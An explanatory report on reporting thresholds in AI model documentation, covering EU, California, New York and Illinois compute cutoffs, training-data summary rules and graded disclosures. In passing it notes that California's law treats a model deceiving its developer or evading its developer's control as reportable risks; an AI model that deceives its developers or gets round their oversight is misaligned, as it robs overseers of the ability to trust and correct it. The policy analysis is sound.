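# Reporting thresholds in AI model documentation and the capabilities they leave out

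## What is a reporting threshold, and what can fall below it?

A reporting threshold is a cutoff below which an AI developer need not report a model, component, result, change or event individually. Laws in the European Union and California contain such cutoffs, as do developers' own safety policies. Some cutoffs are numbers, such as an amount of computing power, while others are terms like "large" or "substantially modified" that someone must interpret in each case.

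### The documents and their readers

Public documentation of AI models began as a voluntary practice. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes several kinds of document. A datasheet explains why a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is good for. A model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives a model's intended uses, test scores and known limits. A system card originally described a whole product in which several models work together, but the term now usually means the document a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. These documents have grown long. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had sections on biological risk, cybersecurity, deception and red-teaming (attempts to provoke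 harmful behaviour) by several outside organisations.

A training summary is narrower, and it is compulsory. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form with three parts: general facts about the model and its data, a list of data sources, and the steps taken to respect copyright reservations and remove illegal content. The Commission intends the summary for copyright holders and private individuals who want to know whether a developer used their work or data. It is also meant for companies building on the model, which may want to check how diverse the data is, and for researchers, who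 may want to study its likely flaws.

Other reports go wholly or partly to governments. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, which the act defines as one trained with more than a set amount of training compute. The developer can use a system card as this report if it contains the required information. The act, reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of such models, whether or not the assessment finds a risk. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a listed kind that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,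 or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter applies to models "with systemic risk", the Act's higher class. Signatories send a detailed Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, and publish a shorter version if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They give the AI Office a detailed description of the model's architecture only if it asks. The Code also provides for sharing information with companies that build on a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. One model can therefore have three or four documents with different levels of detail, and a regulator may have details that the public document omits.

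### Why any report needs a cutoff

A complete account of a large model would include every text in its training data, every intermediate version and the transcript of every test, which is more than anyone could read. NTIA compares idiosyncratic technical documents to dense privacy notices, which put a heavy burden on the people they are meant to inform.

The Commission does not ask for the exact mix of data sources, to protect trade secrets, and it keeps the form simple to spare providers unnecessary work. The Code of Practice ties the level of detail to the size of the risk. The cutoff in California's SB 53 rests on a judgement about where the danger lay in 2025. Legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier,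 may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

These reasons do not all justify the same cutoff. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a detail from a regulator bound by confidentiality than from the public, but compiling the detail takes the same effort whoever reads it.

### Training compute, tokens and fine-tuning

Many cutoffs use technical units. A model contains parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

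Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so a trillion tokens come to about 750 billion words. A common rule of thumb connects the two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate the adjustments. A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and 10 trillion tokens of training data (10^13) needs about 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. For designs that use only a fraction at a time, only the parameters used for each token count.

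Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less data and compute than the original training. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or become good at a particular task. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes both the original training run and any fine-tuning.

All of these units measure quantity. Ten thousand tokens of football reports count the same as ten thousand tokens of virology, and a FLOP count does not measure what the model learned.

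### Five places for a cutoff

A reporting rule can set its cutoff at any of five points, and readers see a detail only if it passes every cutoff that applies to it.

The widest cutoff determines which models and developers a rule covers. The rule requires no reporting on a model below that cutoff, however remarkable one of its abilities may be. Requirements can also increase in steps. Under SB 53, any developer of a frontier model must publish a few basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only developers with high revenue must add summaries of their risk assessments. In the EU, developers must provide a training summary for every general-purpose model, but they must assess and report systemic risks only for models in the higher class.

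Rules differ on which components of a covered model a developer has to name. A component is any identifiable part of a model or product, such as a dataset, a fine-tuned variant, a classifier that screens requests, a router that passes each request to one of several models, or a tool the model can call. Another example is a harness, the software around the model that manages its context, tools and repeated attempts at a task. On the EU form, providers have to name "large" public datasets but can describe the others in general terms. The Code of Practice notes that one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The name on a report's cover therefore may not identify the version tested.

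Models also change after release, so a rule has to specify which changes require a new report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified" version but largely leaves developers to define that phrase, and large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Under the Code of Practice, the test is instead whether a change has materially undermined the developer's earlier case that the risks were acceptable. More training, a new tool or a larger computing budget for each answer could have that effect.

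Developers have even more freedom in choosing which capability results to report. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, but according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. In practice, much depends on the developer's own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. If a result falls below a threshold, the developer can say in one sentence that the model did not reach it, and readers cannot tell how close it came. The AI Office receives more detail, because signatories of the Code must send it all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

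Finally, rules set a cutoff for which events must be reported. California requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer. The EU Code requires reports of serious incidents. It also defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss alone does not trigger the deadline for an incident report.

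### Omitted, merged, redacted or never measured

When a reader looks for a detail and does not find it, the cause may be any of four things.

A developer omits an item when it has the information but leaves it out. OpenAI did this openly in its 2023 technical report for GPT-4. NTIA recounts that the company declined to give further details on model size, hardware, training compute or how the dataset was constructed. A developer can also omit an item without saying so, and readers who don't already suspect that the item exists then have no reason to ask for it.

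A merged item is still covered by the document, but only in a description too general to identify it. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the share of training data from each source, including 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", so readers can't tell whether a given dataset was included.

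Redaction removes specific content from a text. The codified version of SB 53, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, allows a developer to redact where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Californian readers should therefore usually know that something has been removed. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them, but the public version may have "removals". The Code's measure on publication does not require these to be marked, so European readers may not know that sensitive parts are missing.

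A developer may not have tested for an ability, or may have run too few tests to catch a rare behaviour. Even its own files will then lack the finding, but its report can still disclose the gap in testing. For models already on the market before August 2025, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers who cannot supply some of the required information about training data should state and justify the gap. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar principle in *Audit Cards*, where they scored 20 evaluation reports. A report that openly stated and justified the absence of any outside review could earn full marks for that item. Few reports were open about the circumstances of their tests. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.35 for information on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for information on how the developer chose and paid them.

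The four cases can look identical to an outside reader. NTIA complained that differences between documents made it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". Sometimes a reader can infer which case applies. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Whoever ran a test must have used some setting, so most of these gaps are probably omissions, although some values may appear in documents the project did not collect. A second source could rarely fill the gap, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

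Gaps in safety information are harder to interpret. *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in over 90% of them, but safety-critical ones often in fewer than half. A missing safety section may mean that the developer withheld an unfavourable result or that nobody ran the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found developers least transparent about training data, training compute and the use and impact of their models after release. Developers almost certainly know how much compute they used, so they are choosing not to disclose it, but they may never have studied their models' impact. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from the indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition.

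An omission alone doesn't show whether a developer has broken a rule. The EU form lets a provider merge a small public dataset into a general description, but not a large one, and a summary that follows the form may look the same as one that violates it. A regulator can order a developer to hand over information it withheld against the rules, but information that no rule requires will stay unreported until somebody changes the rule or the developer volunteers it. If nobody has run the test that would produce the information, somebody has to run it first.

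### An imaginary model

An invented example makes the cutoffs easier to compare. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 6×10^25 FLOP on 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets. One of those datasets holds 200 billion tokens of laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for lab work. The developer later fine-tunes the model with 1% of the original compute. The model also shows an unwanted behaviour once in every 5,000 runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a task. Each feature is a test of one rule.

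## Which models and developers do not have to report?

The hypothetical model took 6×10^25 FLOP to train, which puts it in the EU's higher class. California, New York and Illinois also have laws on the most advanced models, but the model is too small to be covered by any of them. All of these rules use training compute to decide which models they cover, but the highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest.

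### The EU's two lines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, without a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count if transcribing speech is the only task it does well, and a model below 10^23 FLOP still counts if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

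The Commission picked 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. It checked the figure against eight unnamed models, which show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5×10^22 FLOP and is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 FLOP and puts it above the threshold.

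The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. A model counts as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do above 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be well before training ends.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so a developer whose model lags behind them has a better case than one that has just crossed the threshold with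 a leading model.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the size of the dataset, results on capability tests and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

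### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations for foundation models, which it defines as broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue can therefore train one of the largest models in the world and still have to publish only basic facts.

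Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

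The amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed from its definitions two tests that did not depend on revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York had previously identified large developers by compute. The New York State Senate's earlier text also counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one, meaning trained on its outputs, and the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

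Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The compute threshold is again 10^26, and the revenue test is the same as in the other two states. The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit for large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, and only a handful of models now exceed 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

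None of the three state definitions lets a developer above the threshold avoid reporting by arguing that its model is harmless, or lets an agency require reporting for a model below the threshold.

| Rule | Training compute | Further test | Exceptions | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Possible in both directions | Covered |
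| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate | Covered, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the fuller duties | None | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California | None in the definition | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California | None in the definition | Not covered |

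### What goes into the total

Two developers could do the same work and arrive at different compute totals, so the counting rules matter for models near a threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the original training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges several models into one, it adds up the compute that went into each. It can leave out testing, failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data and the training of separate models that only score the main model's answers.

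A provider can use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, or it can work from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 billion chip-seconds, to train. The chips ran at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so training used roughly 6.6×10^23 FLOP. An estimate like this may be off by up to 30%. For the imaginary model, the true figure would then be between 4.2×10^25 and 7.8×10^25 FLOP, which is on the same side of every threshold. Its later fine-tuning adds 6×10^23 FLOP, which doesn't move it across a threshold either.

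The American laws have one sentence on which compute counts toward the threshold. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The act does not mention synthetic data or merged models, or prescribe how to estimate the total, so a developer close to 10^26 operations has to decide for itself whether to count the compute behind its synthetic data. The EU has a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model, set at one-third of the original model's training compute.

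### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators want to know how dangerous a model could be, but they cannot measure that directly, so they need a proxy. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible proxies by when they become known, how easy they are to measure and whether an outsider can check them. A developer budgets its compute before training begins. It learns the results of capability tests only once it has a model to test, and the model's effect on society only after release. A rule that has to apply during training therefore cannot depend on test results or social effects.

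Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three further advantages that earlier writers had identified. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of machines and a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Algorithms and datasets are much easier to copy and conceal.

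Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let regulated companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and hardly any decided that it did. A cloud provider could in principle confirm a developer's compute, so this weakness may be easier to fix than the others.

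### Where compute misleads

More models exceed any fixed compute threshold each year because training runs keep growing. Ansari estimates that the compute used for the largest runs doubles about every six months. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute, so capable models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. At the ends of the interval, it would take about 17 months or nearly four years,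 and even four years is short compared with how long most statutes stay in force. The estimate concerns how well models predict text, and a particular dangerous skill may spread to smaller models faster or more slowly.

Distillation creates a larger gap, because a small model can gain some of a large model's ability without repeating its training. The EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose a developer spends 2×10^24 FLOP generating private training data with a very large model and another 5×10^24 training a small model on it. The small model's total is 7×10^24, which is below the EU's higher threshold even if the parent took 3×10^26. New York's original clause on distilled models would have covered this case if the compute had cost enough. The EU could still apply the higher threshold's requirements to the model by designating it.

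Specialised biological models may be outside these rules at any size. A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences does not generate language or pictures, and it would be hard to call its data broad or its output general. The Commission's list of excluded examples includes models of weather and physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for models in general but at 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The current state laws have no lower threshold for biological models.

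The last gap concerns inference, the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it. A model can do better at a hard task if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best, and a good harness can improve its results further. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compared the EU's 10^25 presumption, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none of them imposes any duty based on inference. The comparison did not cover the three state laws, but their definitions also count only training. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does extra work when used.

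The finding concerns who has to report. It is a weaker criticism of what the EU requires for models already in its higher class, because a signatory of the Code of Practice may have to revisit its risk assessment when a model is allowed more computation per answer. For models below the threshold, such an increase has no effect on whether the threshold is met.

Some developers might use these gaps on purpose. Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos described several general ways to reach frontier ability under a training threshold, including building on existing models and shifting computation from training to use. Intent is hard to establish, though, because the same methods save money, and a developer may adopt them without considering the law.

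### Models that stay inside the company

A model can be trained with far more than 10^26 operations and still have no public report. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore train a frontier model, let outside experts test it and have its entire staff work with it for months before it has to publish a report. New York copied this definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same one.

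In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had internally deployed a long-horizon model, which can work on a task for long stretches. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on that model, whatever its training compute, as long as any third-party access was only for developing or evaluating it.

California officials may know more than the public because large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. In New York, the responsible office has to agree to any other schedule. Large developers must also publish a general framework that describes how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A frontier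 developer with revenue below $500 million does not have to send summaries or publish a framework.

Some of the harms SB 53 addresses can occur without a model being released to customers. One of the catastrophic risks it lists is a model evading its developer's control, which could happen on the developer's own computers before release. If the developer uses the model to build its successor, the model's abilities may also have their greatest effect during internal use.

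European law instead ties its duties to placing a model on the market, which the European Commission reads to include some internal use. A model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only assists the company's own researchers is harder to classify. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo, which concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties would involve at the point of use. The Commission should at least learn early about a model intended for the market, since the duty to notify can begin during training.

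### A first filter, or the only one

Few people defend compute as a measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to a draft of their report, and the respondents who discussed compute thresholds disagreed on whether to keep them but all accepted that they have significant flaws. Defenders usually argue that compute is an easy way to pick out the few developers that deserve a closer look, whom a regulator can then assess using better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as this kind of first filter. Ansari likewise considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

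Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari summarises, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so a model with more compute is not reliably riskier. If she is right, a filter based on compute will sometimes select the wrong models, and its value depends on whether anybody can correct those mistakes.

The EU can correct the results of its compute threshold in both directions. A provider can argue that a large model is harmless and should not be classed as posing systemic risk, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is dangerous. The second correction is less dependable because somebody has to notice the dangerous capability first, and a provider whose models fall below 10^25 floating-point operations has no duty to look for systemic risks. The American laws have neither procedure, so the result of the initial screen is final. The argument for compute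 as an easy initial screen therefore supports the EU's use of it much better than California's.

The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Capability tests measure potential harm more directly, but experts don't yet agree on which ones to trust. The number of users is a reasonable guide to a model's influence, but a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it. Bommasani and colleagues are also wary of using company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models, and a size test alone could cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering those large companies by applying its revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold. It can still miss small firms that build influential models, because the revenue test was designed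 partly to spare smaller firms the burden.

### How the numbers can change

The European Commission can revise its 10^23 criterion whenever it updates the guidelines. It can also change the 10^25 threshold, or add other indicators to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act has no automatic formula for this. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari reports, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The imaginary model would then not be covered by the presumption in Europe either, and only designation could put it in the higher class.

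California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend whether and how to update them. It must consider international and federal standards and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. It must also consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders could verify the result. The last three considerations all favour a number like training compute over a test of what a model can do.

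The department can only advise on changes to SB 53's definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change them by regulation, but the final version leaves any change to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Starting in 2028, New York's responsible office must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends, and the engrossed Illinois bill calls for a similar report by 2029.

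Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to prepare to replace the measure itself, not just the number. California's review could in theory do that, but the act directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier". As training runs grow, following that instruction would tend to raise the threshold. The Legislature also warned that models behind the frontier may become dangerous, which suggests a lower one, but the act does not direct the department to look for such models.

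## Which training data can go unnamed, and can small amounts change a model?

The EU's lower compute threshold covers the imaginary model, so its developer must publish a training summary. The form for that summary has its own cutoffs, which determine whether the developer must name its dataset of laboratory protocols or can include it in a general description.

### What the form requires

The template that the European Commission published in July 2025 covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from. Size matters only for public datasets and for websites that the provider scraped, or copied using software.

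| Source of the data | What the provider has to name | What it can describe generally |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each one above 3% of all public data in its medium | The rest |
| Websites it scraped | Its crawlers and the top 10% of domains by size (small firms: the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower) | The types of content and website |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Nothing | Only whether it has licences, and for which media |
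| Other private datasets | The main ones that are publicly known | The rest |
| Users of its services | Nothing | The services that collected the data |
| Output of other AI models | General-purpose models on the market | Other models, including its own unreleased ones |
| Anything else, such as examples written by hired experts | Nothing | The source and the data |

A public dataset is a collection that somebody else compiled and anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to it if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of one modality (a medium such as text, images, audio or video) used in training. The provider measures the dataset after filtering, so if it keeps only a tenth of a dataset, only that tenth counts.

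The imaginary developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets, so its 3% cutoff is 300 billion tokens. The protocols come to 200 billion tokens, or 2%, so the developer does not have to name them. That is about 150 billion words, as many as in 1.5 million books of 100,000 words each. The developer still has to describe its unnamed public datasets in general terms, and the suggested details in the template are their medium, type of content, languages and collection dates. A phrase like "scientific and technical text" might be enough.

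Because the cutoff is a percentage, the number of tokens it represents rises with the total. A developer that used the same protocols but only 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name the protocols, which would make up 4% of its data. Developers with the most data, who often build the most capable models, can therefore leave larger datasets unnamed than other developers can.

At most 33 datasets can exceed the 3% cutoff in any one modality, because 34 would add up to more than 102%. It is also possible that no dataset exceeds it. If a provider used 50 text datasets of equal size, each would make up 2% of the text data, and the provider would not have to name any of them.

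A provider cannot avoid the cutoff by splitting a dataset, because the template requires the provider to measure it whole. But the provider does not have to add up separate datasets on the same subject. If 20 laboratories had each published 10 billion tokens of protocols, each collection would make up 0.1% of the imaginary developer's public text, and all 20 could go unnamed.

Readers cannot work out how large an unnamed dataset might be, because the form gives totals only in three bands. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Even if all of a model's text came from public datasets, the 3% cutoff for a model in the middle band could be anywhere from 30 million to 300 billion tokens. For a model in the highest band, the cutoff has no upper limit.

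### Websites and private data

A provider has to list the top 10% of the domain names (such as example.com) that it scraped itself, ranked by how much content it took from each. A large company that scraped 10 million domains would have to list a million of them. A small firm with the same data would list only 1,000, because the list is capped at 1,000 for small firms that scraped more than 20,000 domains. Either list can omit a small site with unusual content. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

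A provider can also get much of the web without scraping it. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages, and the template treats its snapshots as public datasets. A provider that trains on one has to name Common Crawl if it exceeds 3%, but does not have to list any of the websites in it.

Private data can go unnamed at any size. A provider that licenses datasets from rightsholders discloses only that it has such licences and which media they cover, on the reasoning that the rightsholders already know about the deal. It has to name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. If the imaginary developer had bought its protocols from a data broker and nobody outside had heard of the sale, it could leave the dataset unnamed even if the protocols made up half of its training data.

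### What the summary is for

The template's purposes are mostly legal. Researchers are among the intended readers, but the accompanying notice deals mainly with rights such as copyright and data protection. The Commission set the level of detail by weighing those rights against trade secrets, and the notice does not base the 3% figure on any estimate of how much data it takes to change a model.

This helps explain some of the gaps. A copyright holder with a large catalogue benefits most from learning about the biggest collections. Someone worried about dangerous knowledge or sabotage would care much more about a dataset's contents than its size.

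### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for all four media: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

In its list of large public datasets, OpenAI named only Common Crawl, and did not say which of Common Crawl's regularly published snapshots it used. It described the other public datasets as broad collections from public repositories and specialised websites, including "scientific and technical content" and source code. That description would also cover the imaginary developer's protocols.

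OpenAI also ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets but named none. Under the 3% rule, this is possible only if it used at least 34 public datasets in each medium, because with 33 or fewer, at least one must exceed 3%. OpenAI may well have used that many, or it may have counted differently, since it says it used audio and video partly as transcripts. The summary does not give enough information to tell.

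OpenAI named the crawler it used to scrape websites, GPTBot, and gave a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI instead gave types of domain, such as academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and regional portals. OpenAI also left small public datasets unnamed, which the template allows, but the template has no exception that lets a large company replace the list of domains with categories. It is up to the AI Office to decide whether OpenAI has broken the law.

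Other answers are also hard to interpret. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, OpenAI added a third box, "other", instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to non-public content. It said it had obtained private data from other parties covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the data included biology.

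### How outsiders graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, presents a way to compare these documents. It turns the form into 242 questions, 46 of them about scraped data. An evaluator gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and questions about key details carry more weight. Averages of these scores produce two grades. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

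By January 2026 they had found four summaries and one similar file, which Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model without calling it a training summary.

| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9%, A | 97.1%, A+ |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0%, B+ | 71.1%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0%, B+ | 94.7%, A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5%, B+ | 86.0%, B+ |
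| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3%, D | 24.5%, F |

The strongest early summaries came from small and open projects. In a separate March article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. They argued that if small research teams could fill in the form, well-funded companies could too. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026.

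One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, so the scores are not two independent judgements. Blankvoort and colleagues also counted optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers who gave more than the minimum, so a summary that meets only the legal requirements can lose points. A summary can also get a good grade even if readers learn little about the data from it. Bria AI, for example, got an A for usefulness after saying that it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little.

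Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Trinity group, reports that most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. None of the providers had listed the websites they crawled, so OpenAI's later summary for Astra followed common practice in omitting them. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not identify the version, so no one can look up the pages it contained. The group also had trouble finding the summaries, and OpenAI's were linked from a general help page about the AI Act.

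AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Four have an A or A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and all four come from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta has a D+ for usefulness. The group also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one, including 14 from Google. It calls that analysis preliminary, and some of those models may be versions that another summary covers.

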